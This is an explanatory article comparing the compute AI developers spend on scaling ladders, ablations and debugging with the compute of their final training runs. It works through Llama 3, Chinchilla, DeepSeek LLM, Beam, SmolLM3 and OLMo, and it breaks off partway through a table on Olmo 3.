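# How Much Compute AI Developers Spend on Scaling Experiments Compared with Their Flagship Training Runs

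## What is being compared: experiments, flagship runs and three ways to count

Before an AI developer trains a large language model for release, it trains many smaller ones to help decide how big the large model should be, what data to train on and which settings to use. These small runs also let the developer find out if the plan is wrong while mistakes still waste little compute. The *flagship run*, or final training run, produces the released model. It includes post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

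It is surprisingly hard to say how much computing power, or compute, the experiments take relative to the flagship run. The planned series of small runs that developers describe in their technical reports used about one percent as much compute as the flagship run, or less. But Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that final runs made up only about 10 to 23 percent of what three AI companies spent on research compute. At face value, this means the rest of research cost three to nine times as much as the flagship runs.

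### Why developers experiment on small models

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are tuned during training so that the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. The largest models take months to train on huge clusters of chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Developers don't repeat a run of that size many times to find the best learning rate.

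So developers test ideas in smaller runs and apply what they learn to the large one. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of building its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, describes two ways to do this. A developer can keep the model at full size and train it on less data, as Hugging Face did when it ran some SmolLM3 tests on 100 billion tokens, compared with 11 trillion for the final run. Or it can shrink the model, as the developers of Kimi K2 did when they tested ideas for a trillion-parameter model on one with 3 billion parameters.

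What lets small runs say anything quantitative about large ones is a *scaling law*, a fitted curve of loss against compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, here for a model with P parameters and D tokens of data:

loss = L₀ + a / P^α + b / D^β

L₀ is a floor that no amount of training can lower, and the other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Compute is proportional to P times D. If the developer splits each compute budget optimally between P and D, the part of the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α+β). If α and β are both 0.3, for example, the exponent is 0.15, and every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above the floor by about 29 percent. A developer who has fitted the constants on small runs can estimate the loss of a much bigger run and work out how to divide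 its compute budget between parameters and data.

This is harder than it sounds. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which calls small-scale experiments ubiquitous in language model development, also warns that on some benchmarks models do no better than chance until their compute budget is large. Small runs can't reveal the abilities those benchmarks test, which is one reason to run larger tests as well.

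### The kinds of run

A *scaling ladder* is a planned series of training runs at rising compute budgets, called *rungs*, that the developer uses to predict the flagship run. Meta built one for Llama 3. The *extrapolation factor* is the flagship run's compute divided by that of the largest run on the ladder. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on a coding test from runs with 1,000 times less compute.

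The extrapolation factor largely determines how much compute the ladder uses. If each rung has one run and uses ten times the compute of the rung below, all the lower rungs together add only about 11 percent to the compute of the top rung. A ladder whose top rung uses a hundredth of the flagship run's compute therefore uses about 1.1 percent of the flagship's compute in total. With ten runs on every rung, the total is about 11 percent.

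An *ablation* changes one ingredient, such as a data source or a detail of the architecture, and holds everything else constant to measure the effect. An experiment can be both an ablation and a ladder, as when a developer runs the same ladder twice with two different data mixes.

A *derisking run* is a larger rehearsal that tests whether the planned recipe and infrastructure still work near full scale. Others use the term more broadly. Hugging Face calls any change "derisked" once a test has shown that it helps without doing unacceptable harm elsewhere, and Epoch AI uses "derisking runs" for all the experimental runs before a final one. The first, narrower meaning is more useful for counting, because a single rehearsal near full scale can use more compute than an entire ladder.

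Developers also use compute in ways that technical reports seldom cover at length. Some training runs fail, as when Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens, and others succeed but produce models that the developer never releases. Synthetic data generation, in which an existing model writes training material for a new one, also uses compute. *Research compute* includes all of this as well as the final runs, and excludes only the compute that serves customers.

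### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For the transformer, the standard design of language models, a simple rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. To process the token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding 4 more. OpenAI counted this way in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so only those active parameters count.

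Hugging Face's standard ablation, for example, trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 10⁹ × 45 × 10⁹, or 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The flagship model, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, which gives about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. One ablation therefore used roughly 0.14 percent as much compute as the flagship run.

The rule is approximate. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) made a fuller count for three Llama 2 models and got totals 12 to 20 percent higher than the rule gives. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) found that estimates based on parameters and estimates based on hardware differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. These errors are tolerable when the overhead figures in dispute differ by a factor of several hundred.

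A *GPU-hour* is one accelerator chip reserved for one hour, whether busy or idle. Hugging Face ran its ablation on eight H100s in about a day and a half, or roughly 300 GPU-hours. That would cost about $600 at $2 per GPU-hour, a price in line with the market trend Epoch AI reports.

*Model FLOP utilization* (MFU), the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into useful model computation, links FLOP to GPU-hours. Each chip in the Hugging Face ablation processed 42,000 tokens per second. At 6 billion FLOP per token, that is about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, against a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for an H100, so MFU was around 25 percent. This is fairly ordinary; the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for pretraining in steady state and 18 percent when the warm-up after restarts is included. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains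 that a chip can look busy while its MFU is low because moving data to and from memory has become the bottleneck.

Denain and Wu convert FLOP into money with the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The same number of FLOP costs more at a lower MFU because it takes more GPU-hours. If a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP on a flagship run at 30 percent MFU and another 10²⁴ FLOP on experiments at 10 percent MFU, all on H100s at $2 per GPU-hour, the flagship run takes about 0.94 million GPU-hours and costs $1.9 million. The experiments take 2.8 million GPU-hours and cost $5.6 million. Experiments therefore account for half of the total FLOP but three quarters of the total cost.

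Lower utilization in research than in final runs would make the gap between development and final runs smaller in FLOP than in dollars or GPU-hours, because each dollar of research would buy fewer FLOP. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) write in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that it would make the gap even larger in FLOP, which is incorrect.

Denain and Wu attribute the lower efficiency of experiments to waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging, which is plausible, but they don't measure the difference. Large runs also lose efficiency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that communication between chips adds an overhead of 10 to 15 percent at 64 GPUs, and that splitting a model into four successive stages leaves chips idle for another 15 to 25 percent of the time. An ablation that runs smoothly on eight chips may well have a higher MFU than the flagship run it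 informs. The case for low utilization in research rests mostly on the idle hours around the experiments, which the company pays for but which don't appear in the log of any one run.

### Three ratios for the same quantities

Let E be the compute used for experiments and F the compute used for the flagship run. The *overhead ratio* is E/F. The *final-run share* is F/(E+F). The *total multiplier* is (E+F)/F, or 1 + E/F, which is the reciprocal of the final-run share.

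| Overhead ratio | Final-run share | Total multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 20% | 5 |
| 9 | 10% | 10 |

"Experiments were 50 percent" can mean half of the flagship run's compute or half of total compute, and researchers confuse the two even when citing their own results. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 459 megawatt-hours for developing a series of models and 913 for the training runs themselves. In energy terms, that is an overhead ratio of 0.5 and a final-run share of 67 percent. The follow-up by Morrison, Smith and Strubell cites the earlier result as development taking about 50 percent of total compute, which would mean an overhead ratio of 1.

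### Three boundaries

None of the ratios means much until it is clear which experiments are in E.

The *ladder boundary* counts only the scaling ladder. It suits someone who wants to know how much compute it takes to predict a large run, and published model sizes and token counts are often enough to calculate that figure.

With the *project boundary*, E covers all the work on one model: the ladder, ablations, rehearsals, failed runs and debugging. Calculating it requires the developer to keep records and publish them, as Hugging Face did for SmolLM3. Synthetic data is hard to classify under this boundary. Morrison, Smith and Strubell list it separately from development, partly because generating it used different chips, whose hours are not comparable.

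The ratio also depends on what the experiments are compared with. Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues*, a set of lessons on post-training experiments, says that developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs, but those runs may be a small part of the flagship total. If post-training takes 2 percent of flagship compute and developing the recipe takes 50 times that, the experiments use as much compute as the whole flagship run.

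The *company boundary* includes all research compute over a period, as in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. F is then the sum of all final runs in the period, and E is the rest, including synthetic data, basic research, models that were never released and early work on next year's products. This is the right boundary for measuring how much compute a developer's research uses, but it is of little use for estimating how much any one model needed.

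Official figures for training compute mostly cover only F, so a developer could run ten times as many experiments and report the same figure. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, lets developers leave out exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data, but counts the compute used to generate non-public data for the final model, including samples the developer throws away. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches.

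Most of the apparent disagreement about how much compute experiments use comes from comparing figures for different boundaries. For example, a company might train one flagship model in a year, using 100 units of compute. The ladder for that model uses 1 unit, and all the experiments for it, including the ladder, use 60. All the company's research that year, excluding the flagship run, uses 900. The final-run share can then be correctly reported as 99 percent at the ladder boundary, 62.5 percent at the project boundary or 10 percent at the company boundary.

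## Published scaling ladders, counted run by run

Meta disclosed enough about its Llama 3 scaling ladder for an outsider to estimate how much compute it used. Its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the range of compute budgets and model sizes and plots the individual runs. The flagship has 405 billion parameters, and Meta budgeted 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain it. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, that is enough compute for about 15.6 trillion tokens.

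All the runs on a ladder like this are pretraining runs, so the fairest comparison is with the flagship's pretraining compute. Including post-training in the flagship's total would make the ratios smaller.

### From small runs to a 405-billion-parameter model

To find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data, Meta trained models of several sizes at each of ten compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. The models ranged from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. At a fixed budget, a larger model is trained on fewer tokens. Loss is higher when the model is too small to make good use of the data or too large to be trained on enough of it, so plotting loss against tokens for one budget gives a U-shaped curve, known as an *IsoFLOP curve*. Meta fitted a parabola to each curve and took its minimum as the best choice for that budget.

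The next step was to see how the best choice moves as the budget C grows. Meta assumed a power law for the best number of tokens:

best tokens = A × C^α

Meta's fit gave α = 0.53 and A = 0.29. Extrapolating it to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave 16.55 trillion tokens and a model of 402 billion parameters. The printed constants give only about 10.5 trillion tokens because the exponent is rounded; an exponent of 0.537 gives 15.8 trillion. Meta also noticed that the curves get flatter around the minimum at larger budgets, so a slightly wrong model size does little harm, and it settled on 405 billion parameters.

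Meta also used the ladder to forecast benchmark scores, which is harder because small models often do no better than chance. First, it took the best model at each of the ladder's compute budgets and fitted a straight line relating training compute to the probability a model assigns to the correct answers. Then it fitted an S-shaped curve relating that probability to the share of questions answered correctly. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was slightly below the flagship's final score.

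The ladder models were not enough for the second step, so Meta added the older Llama 2 models, which had used much more compute. The largest, with 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, 84 times as much as a run on the ladder's top rung. Meta had already trained those models, so the forecast appears to take less compute than it would for a developer starting from nothing.

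### Adding up the Llama 3 ladder

One run at each of the ten budgets comes to

(0.006 + 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 1 + 3 + 10) × 10²¹ ≈ 1.5 × 10²² FLOP

which is 0.04 percent of the flagship's compute. The top budget makes up two thirds of the sum and the top two make up 86 percent. The total therefore depends mostly on how many large runs Meta did.

Meta's plot shows about 133 runs, an average of 13.3 per budget. The table gives the estimated overhead ratio for 13.3 runs per budget and for some other counts, assuming the same number of runs at every budget.

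| Runs per budget | Ladder compute (FLOP) | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.1 × 10²² | 0.24% |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 0.40% |
| 13.3 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 0.53% |
| 20 | 3.0 × 10²³ | 0.80% |

Assuming an even spread probably overstates the compute used, because developers tend to do fewer runs at the largest budgets. Lourie and colleagues recommend doing many runs at small scales and only a few at the scale nearest the target, though those few still take most of the compute. If Meta did six runs at the top budget and spread the other 127 evenly across the smaller ones, the ratio would be 0.35 percent.

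The Llama 3 ladder used somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 percent as much compute as the flagship. During pretraining, Meta got about 400 teraFLOP per second from each of 16,384 H100s. At that speed, the same cluster would need 67 days for the flagship and less than nine hours for all 133 ladder runs.

Counting points on a plot can miss runs. In *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), each point on the ladder is the best result of a search over learning rates, and the developers also searched over batch sizes for one model at each budget. If every point on Meta's plot were the best of three runs, the overhead ratio would be 1.6 percent. But Meta describes a fixed range of learning rates depending on model size and mentions no such search, so the lower figures are more likely.

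An error in fitting a scaling ladder can waste more compute than the ladder itself used. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) extracted the points from Meta's plot and fitted the whole loss formula at once, instead of a parabola per budget. They found that Meta's method had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 percent. A model with a better balance of parameters and tokens could have reached the same loss with 6.5 percent less compute. That saving is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly twelve times the compute used for the whole ladder.

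Czech and colleagues estimate the cost of the waste at $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from about $0.4 million to $2.9 million, assuming 50 percent utilization and $2 per H100-hour. The central estimate should be about twice as high at the H100's usual 16-bit peak rate.

Meta could have fixed most of the error without a bigger ladder, by placing its runs better or by fitting the same runs better. The error came mostly from budgets where the model sizes lay too far to one side of the minimum, or where the curve was nearly flat. When Czech and colleagues dropped those points, the two methods almost agreed. Their estimate assumes that the standard loss formula still holds at 3,800 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and nobody can check that without training more very large models.

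### What the Llama 3 ladder leaves out

Meta used the ladder to choose the model's size and predict its performance. It also ran experiments for other purposes, but reported few of them in enough detail to count the runs.

Meta chose the data mix with similar scaling experiments. For each candidate mix, it trained several small models and used them to predict how a large model would perform, and it repeated this many times. These experiments probably used far less compute than ten copies of the 133-run ladder, which would take about 5 percent of the flagship's compute. Meta then trained a larger model on the winning mix and tested it on benchmarks. The report doesn't give that model's size, but this one run could have used more compute than the whole ladder. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, for example, would take 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the ladder's total.

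To judge small specialized datasets, Meta took an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through training and trained it on another 40 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero, a procedure called *annealing*. The new dataset made up 30 percent of those tokens. One test takes about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.005 percent of the flagship's compute, which is why Meta preferred this method to running a scaling experiment for every dataset. A hundred tests would use about as much compute as the ladder.

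When Meta annealed the 8-billion-parameter model on the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, its validation scores rose by 24 percent on one and 6.4 percent on the other, but the gains were negligible on the 405-billion-parameter flagship. Meta had to anneal the flagship itself to find this out, and training a model of that size on 40 billion tokens takes 9.7 × 10²² FLOP, about half as much compute as the ladder.

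Meta reports that the three Llama 3 models took 39.3 million GPU-hours to train, including 30.84 million for the 405-billion-parameter flagship. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models together therefore took 27 percent as much as the flagship. Because Meta released them as products, it makes more sense to count them as final runs than as experiments. In a comparison of the flagship run with everything else Meta trained for Llama 3, these two models would account for far more compute than the scaling ladder.

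### Chinchilla, DeepSeek LLM and GPT-4

Meta took its method from DeepMind, which had used it two years earlier for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind trained over 400 models to learn how to split compute between parameters and data. About 124 of them belong to IsoFLOP curves at nine compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. If DeepMind spread these runs evenly across the budgets, they used about 7 × 10²² FLOP, or 12 percent of the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Chinchilla. Including the rest of the 400 models would raise that share.

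Chinchilla's ratio of ladder compute to flagship compute is more than twenty times Llama 3's, even though Meta used the same nine compute budgets and added just a tenth, larger one. Llama 3's ladder used nearly three times as much compute as Chinchilla's, but its flagship used 65 times as much. DeepMind also trained Chinchilla to test the scaling law, so the experiments were the main point of the project.

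Even with all those runs, DeepMind's estimates of optimal training compute depended on how it fitted the data. For a 400-million-parameter model, well within the range of the experiments, the parabola method gave 1.84 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the fit of the full formula gave 2.21 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a difference of 20 percent. The two estimates differed by a factor of 2.5 for a 67-billion-parameter model, close to Chinchilla's size, and by a factor of 3.6 for a 1-trillion-parameter model.

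DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used a much smaller ladder for DeepSeek LLM in 2024. It trained about ten models at each of eight compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per model. If each budget was about three times the one below, the ladder used 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. The flagship, a 67-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the overhead ratio was roughly 0.6 percent. DeepSeek said it extrapolated to 1,000 times the compute of the small runs, but by the simple rule, the flagship used closer to 2,700 times the compute of a run at the largest budget.

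OpenAI published only the extrapolation factors for GPT-4, not how many smaller runs it did or how much compute GPT-4 used. It predicted the final loss from runs with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and a coding score from runs with one thousandth. A ladder with ten runs per rung and a tenfold increase in compute between rungs would use about 0.1 percent of GPT-4's compute if its largest runs were at one ten-thousandth, and 1.1 percent if they were at one thousandth. Outsiders can't rule out a hundred runs per rung, which would make both figures ten times larger.

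### Ladders from 2026

Some more recent ladders include models much closer in scale to the flagship. The most detailed account from a commercial developer is the *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the American company Reflection. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters (those used on each token). Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The models in its ladder range from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters.

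Reflection doesn't list the FLOP of each rung, but it kept the number of tokens per active parameter constant across the ladder within each experiment, so the FLOP can be estimated. The flagship had about 1,017 tokens per parameter. At the same ratio, a 6-billion-parameter model would train on 6.1 trillion tokens and use 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 6.6 percent of the flagship's pretraining compute, and slightly more than all 133 runs of the Llama 3 ladder together. If each model on the ladder is twice the size of the one below, training each of them once would use about 9 percent of the flagship's pretraining compute.

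The estimate would be too high if Reflection trained its ladder on fewer tokens per parameter. However, Reflection reports predictable scaling across four orders of magnitude of compute. That fits a constant token ratio, under which compute grows by a factor of about 6,100 between 300 million and 23.4 billion parameters.

Reflection mainly used the ladder to decide which changes to the recipe were worth keeping. It first trained a baseline at each size and fitted a curve of loss against compute. It then trained models with the proposed change and calculated the *compute efficiency*:

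compute efficiency = compute the baseline would need for the same loss / compute actually used

A value of 1.2 means the baseline would need 20 percent more compute to do as well. Reflection accepted a change if it reliably raised efficiency across sizes without making training unstable or hurting benchmark scores. Differences under 5 percent could be noise, and models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters gave little useful signal.

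Every change to the pretraining recipe had to go through this process, including changes to the data and to numerical precision, so the total compute depends heavily on the number of tests. At 1,017 tokens per parameter, one run with a billion active parameters uses 0.18 percent of the flagship's pretraining compute, and a hundred such runs use 18 percent. Reflection limited the number of large runs by bundling many proposals together before training the next size up. It doesn't say how many changes it tested or how often it trained the 6-billion-parameter model, so outsiders can't calculate the total.

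For Beam, the ladder's share also depends on whether post-training counts as part of the flagship run. Pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 chips. The main reinforcement learning run, in which the model learned from its own attempts at tasks, took another four weeks on 10,500 chips of the same type. Together they used about 2.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining alone. One pass through the ladder is 9 percent of pretraining compute, and about 3 percent of the combined total if the ladder runs used the chips as efficiently as pretraining did.

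Delphi, a set of runs from the open research project Marin, lets us count the compute used to make a forecast separately from the compute used to check it. According to *Meta Models* (2026), researchers can fit scaling laws to 81 runs with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, then test those laws on seven larger runs: three at 10²¹ FLOP, three at 10²² and one at 10²³. The last run uses 333 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. If the 81 runs were spread evenly over five budgets about a factor of three apart, together they would use 7 percent as much compute as the final run. The six intermediate runs together use 33 percent as much as the final run.

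Most of that 33 percent comes from training three copies at 10²² FLOP. A company training an ordinary flagship might train only one copy, using 10 percent of the flagship's compute. That single check would still use more compute than all the runs used to make the forecast.

The table compares the ladders. The overhead ratios are estimates based on the assumptions above. Except where stated, they cover only the runs the developer used to fit its curves.

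| Model | Top rung (FLOP) | Flagship pretraining (FLOP) | Extrapolation factor | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 3 × 10²¹ | 5.8 × 10²³ | 190 | about 12% |
| DeepSeek LLM (2024) | 3 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10²³ | 2,700 | about 0.6% |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 10²² | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3,800 | 0.2–0.5% |
| Delphi (2026) | 3 × 10²⁰ | 10²³ | 333 | about 7%; 40% with the intermediate runs |
| Beam (2026) | 2.2 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 15 | about 9% for a single pass |

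The usual figure of one percent or less fits DeepSeek LLM and Llama 3, whose developers extrapolated by a factor of thousands. It doesn't fit the other three. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, also built a ladder using about one percent of its target model's compute, but it set out to make the prediction with little compute.

Some researchers publish a ladder with no flagship. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026), a study of sparser model designs, lists the compute for each of its ten rungs, from 7.3 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Running each rung once takes 6.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, half of it on the top rung. These exact figures also help check estimates for other ladders. For the top rung, the simple rule gives only 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP if it leaves out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and back. The true figure is 1.6 times as high. The ratio is larger on the lower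 rungs, but they add little to the total.

### Studies that serve many models

Each ladder so far has supported one flagship. Some studies produce a rule that a developer can reuse, so the overhead depends on how many models share the study's compute.

The largest published example comes from StepFun, a Chinese AI company. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, wanted a formula for two settings that every training run needs: the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, and the batch size, the number of tokens the model processes before each step. They trained 3,700 models from scratch on about 100 trillion tokens in total, which took nearly a million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the result, called *Step Law*, is

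learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571

The Step Law paper tests its formula on 120 training runs of a held-out model with 1 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens and with different settings. The settings Step Law predicted gave a loss within about 0.1 percent of the lowest found. Those from the earlier formulas in the comparison gave losses between 0.4 and 1 percent above the lowest.

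Step Law's million GPU-hours equal about 36 percent of the 2.8 million H800-hours that DeepSeek reported for training DeepSeek-V3. The study is smaller when measured in FLOP. If the models used no more than about a billion parameters per token, training on 100 trillion tokens took at most 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The chips could have done about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time at their peak rate, so utilization was 17 percent or less. Step Law used about 3 percent as many GPU-hours as the Llama 3 flagship but at most 1.6 percent as many FLOP, so in this case the experiments used chips less efficiently than a large final run.

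Suppose that n flagship runs use the result. If S is the cost of the shared study, E the cost of the experiments specific to one model and F the cost of its flagship run, then

overhead ratio = (E + S/n) / F

The table shows only the shared part, S/(nF), for a study of a million GPU-hours.

| Flagships sharing the study | 2.8 million GPU-hours each | 31 million GPU-hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 3.2% |
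| 5 | 7.1% | 0.65% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 0.16% |

Dividing the study's GPU-hours equally among flagships can mislead when the flagships differ in size. If one flagship takes 3 million GPU-hours and another takes 30 million, equal shares add 17 percent to the first and 1.7 percent to the second, while shares proportional to compute add 3 percent to each. The choice affects only the figures for individual models. StepFun's total research compute includes the whole study in the year the company ran it, however many later models use its results.

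StepFun published the formula, so other developers can use it without repeating the runs. Developers commonly borrow results in this way. To set Beam's learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large), Reflection took several exponents from earlier papers and used small runs to fit only the remaining four constants. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* relies on DeepSeek's finding that models trained with the same compute have similar optimal settings, so it describes a full search on one model per compute budget and only a narrow search on the others. Reusing earlier results reduced the compute both developers needed for their own ladders.

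Scaling rules taken from another developer's experiments can fail outside the range of those experiments. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) tested StepFun's formula on models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters, far below the 60 million of the smallest models in StepFun's fit. The formula's learning rates were typically four times too high, and individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 6.6 times too high. The error shrank as the models grew, from a factor of 5 at the smallest size to 3.3 at the largest. A flagship is far larger than the models in StepFun's fit, and the size of the error at that scale can't be inferred from tests on tiny models. A developer who wants to know it has to do some runs of its own.

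## Complete GPU-hour records from open model projects

Most developers that publish GPU-hours give them only for the final run. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, reports a total of about 250,000 GPU-hours, all from the stages of the final training. A few open projects have also published how many GPU-hours their experiments used. In those records, the overhead ratio at the project boundary ranges from about 0.5 to nearly 5. The Llama 3 ladder, by comparison, used at most about half a percent as much compute as its flagship.

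### Ai2's early OLMo models

Ai2 recorded the resources it used to develop its early OLMo models, the largest of which has 13 billion parameters. In their 2025 paper, Morrison and colleagues count 813 development runs, including failed ones, which took 680,000 GPU-hours in total. Development used half as much energy as the final runs, 459 megawatt-hours (MWh) against 913. Ai2 used the experiments to make training more stable, compare ways of setting the initial parameters, choose the training settings and data mix, and test recipes for *mid-training*, a shorter stage after the main pretraining that uses more carefully chosen data.

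Ai2 trained six of the 13 models in the final-run total for internal experiments and never released them. These six used 84 MWh, and counting them as experiments raises the ratio of experiment energy to final-run energy from 0.50 to 0.66.

The ratio in GPU-hours is harder to work out. Morrison and colleagues give a total of 1.65 million GPU-hours, which would leave 970,000 for the final runs and make the ratio 0.70. But 913 MWh over 970,000 GPU-hours is about 940 watts per GPU. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, or 840 with the data center's 20 percent overhead, so the two totals can't cover the same runs. Most likely, the GPU-hour total leaves out a 7-billion-parameter model that Ai2 trained on the supercomputer LUMI. Without that model's 149 MWh, the average falls to about 790 watts, which is plausible for H100s in steady training. With the model excluded, the ratio is 0.60 in energy and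 0.70 in GPU-hours.

The ratio also varies a lot with model size. The table uses the original classification, which counts the unreleased models as final runs. The development figure for 1 billion parameters is the total minus the other groups.

| Model size | Development (MWh) | Final runs (MWh) | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 19 | 17 | 1.1 |
| 1 billion | 109 | 30 | 3.6 |
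| 7 billion | 196 | 582 | 0.34 |
| 13 billion | 116 | 230 | 0.50 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 19 | 54 | 0.35 |

Experiments with 1-billion-parameter models take little enough compute to run often, and Ai2 also uses the results to develop larger models. Ai2 therefore probably didn't need 3.6 times the energy used to train a 1-billion-parameter model just to develop that model. Comparing all the experiments with all the final runs makes more sense than calculating a ratio for each size.

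To measure energy, Ai2 logged the power of the GPUs in one server during each run and multiplied by the number of servers. This leaves out the other hardware in the servers, so the true totals are higher. The ratio of experiments to final runs should be less affected, because the omission applies to both.

### SmolLM3, line by line

Hugging Face published a simpler record for SmolLM3. Hugging Face lists the number of GPUs and the days for each kind of work:

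| Work | GPUs | Days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 |
| Pretraining ablations | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
| Mid-training ablations | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 384 and 192 | 3 and 4 | 46,080 |

The last three lines are the experiments:

E = 69,120 + 46,080 + 46,080 = 161,280 GPU-hours

E/F = 161,280 / 276,480 = 0.58

The final-run share is therefore 63 percent and the total multiplier is 1.58. However, Hugging Face's text gives 20 days of pretraining ablations instead of 15. If 20 is right, the experiments took another 23,040 GPU-hours and their ratio to the final run is 0.67.

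Hugging Face used more than a quarter of the experiment compute on an unforeseen problem. The main run processed 11 trillion tokens in 30 days, so the trillion tokens that the team had to discard would have taken about 2.7 days. That roughly matches the table's three days on 384 GPUs, which amount to 10 percent of the main run. Debugging took the other four days, on half as many GPUs.

The remaining 115,200 GPU-hours went to over 100 ablations. Hugging Face's architecture ablations covered attention (how the model relates tokens to each other), positional encoding (how it keeps track of their order) and whether the input and output layers should share parameters. The team ran these on a mix of English web pages, mathematics and code, and used other ablations to compare data mixes. The mid-training ablations included tests of whether adding more long documents, such as books and code repositories,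 helped the model handle longer texts, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*.

These ablations used 42 percent as many GPU-hours as the main run, about what their sizes would suggest. A standard ablation, with a 1-billion-parameter model, used about 0.14 percent of the flagship's FLOP. One that trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens used about 0.9 percent. A hundred of the small ablations would total 14 percent and a hundred of the large ones about 90 percent, so a mixture of the two could total 42 percent.

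Because Hugging Face multiplied the number of GPUs by the number of days, the figures include any time the GPUs were idle. They exclude all post-training, including the experiments for it, and the earlier work that SmolLM3 relied on. Hugging Face already had a working recipe from SmolLM2 and a pretraining dataset built for its previous models, and it started from the architecture of Meta's Llama 3.2. A team without any of these would have needed more experiments.

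### Olmo 3, where experiments outweighed the final runs

The most detailed record is for Olmo 3, a later Ai2 family with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each size has a version that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. In their 2026 follow-up, Morrison and colleagues report 1.49 million GPU-hours for all the final runs and 6.85 million for development. Development therefore used 4.6 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs, which made up 18 percent of the total.

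They also break the figures down by stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and preference tuning trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Stage | Development (thousand GPU-hours) | Final runs (thousand GPU-hours) | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,790 | 1,285 | 2.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,419 | 62 | 39 |
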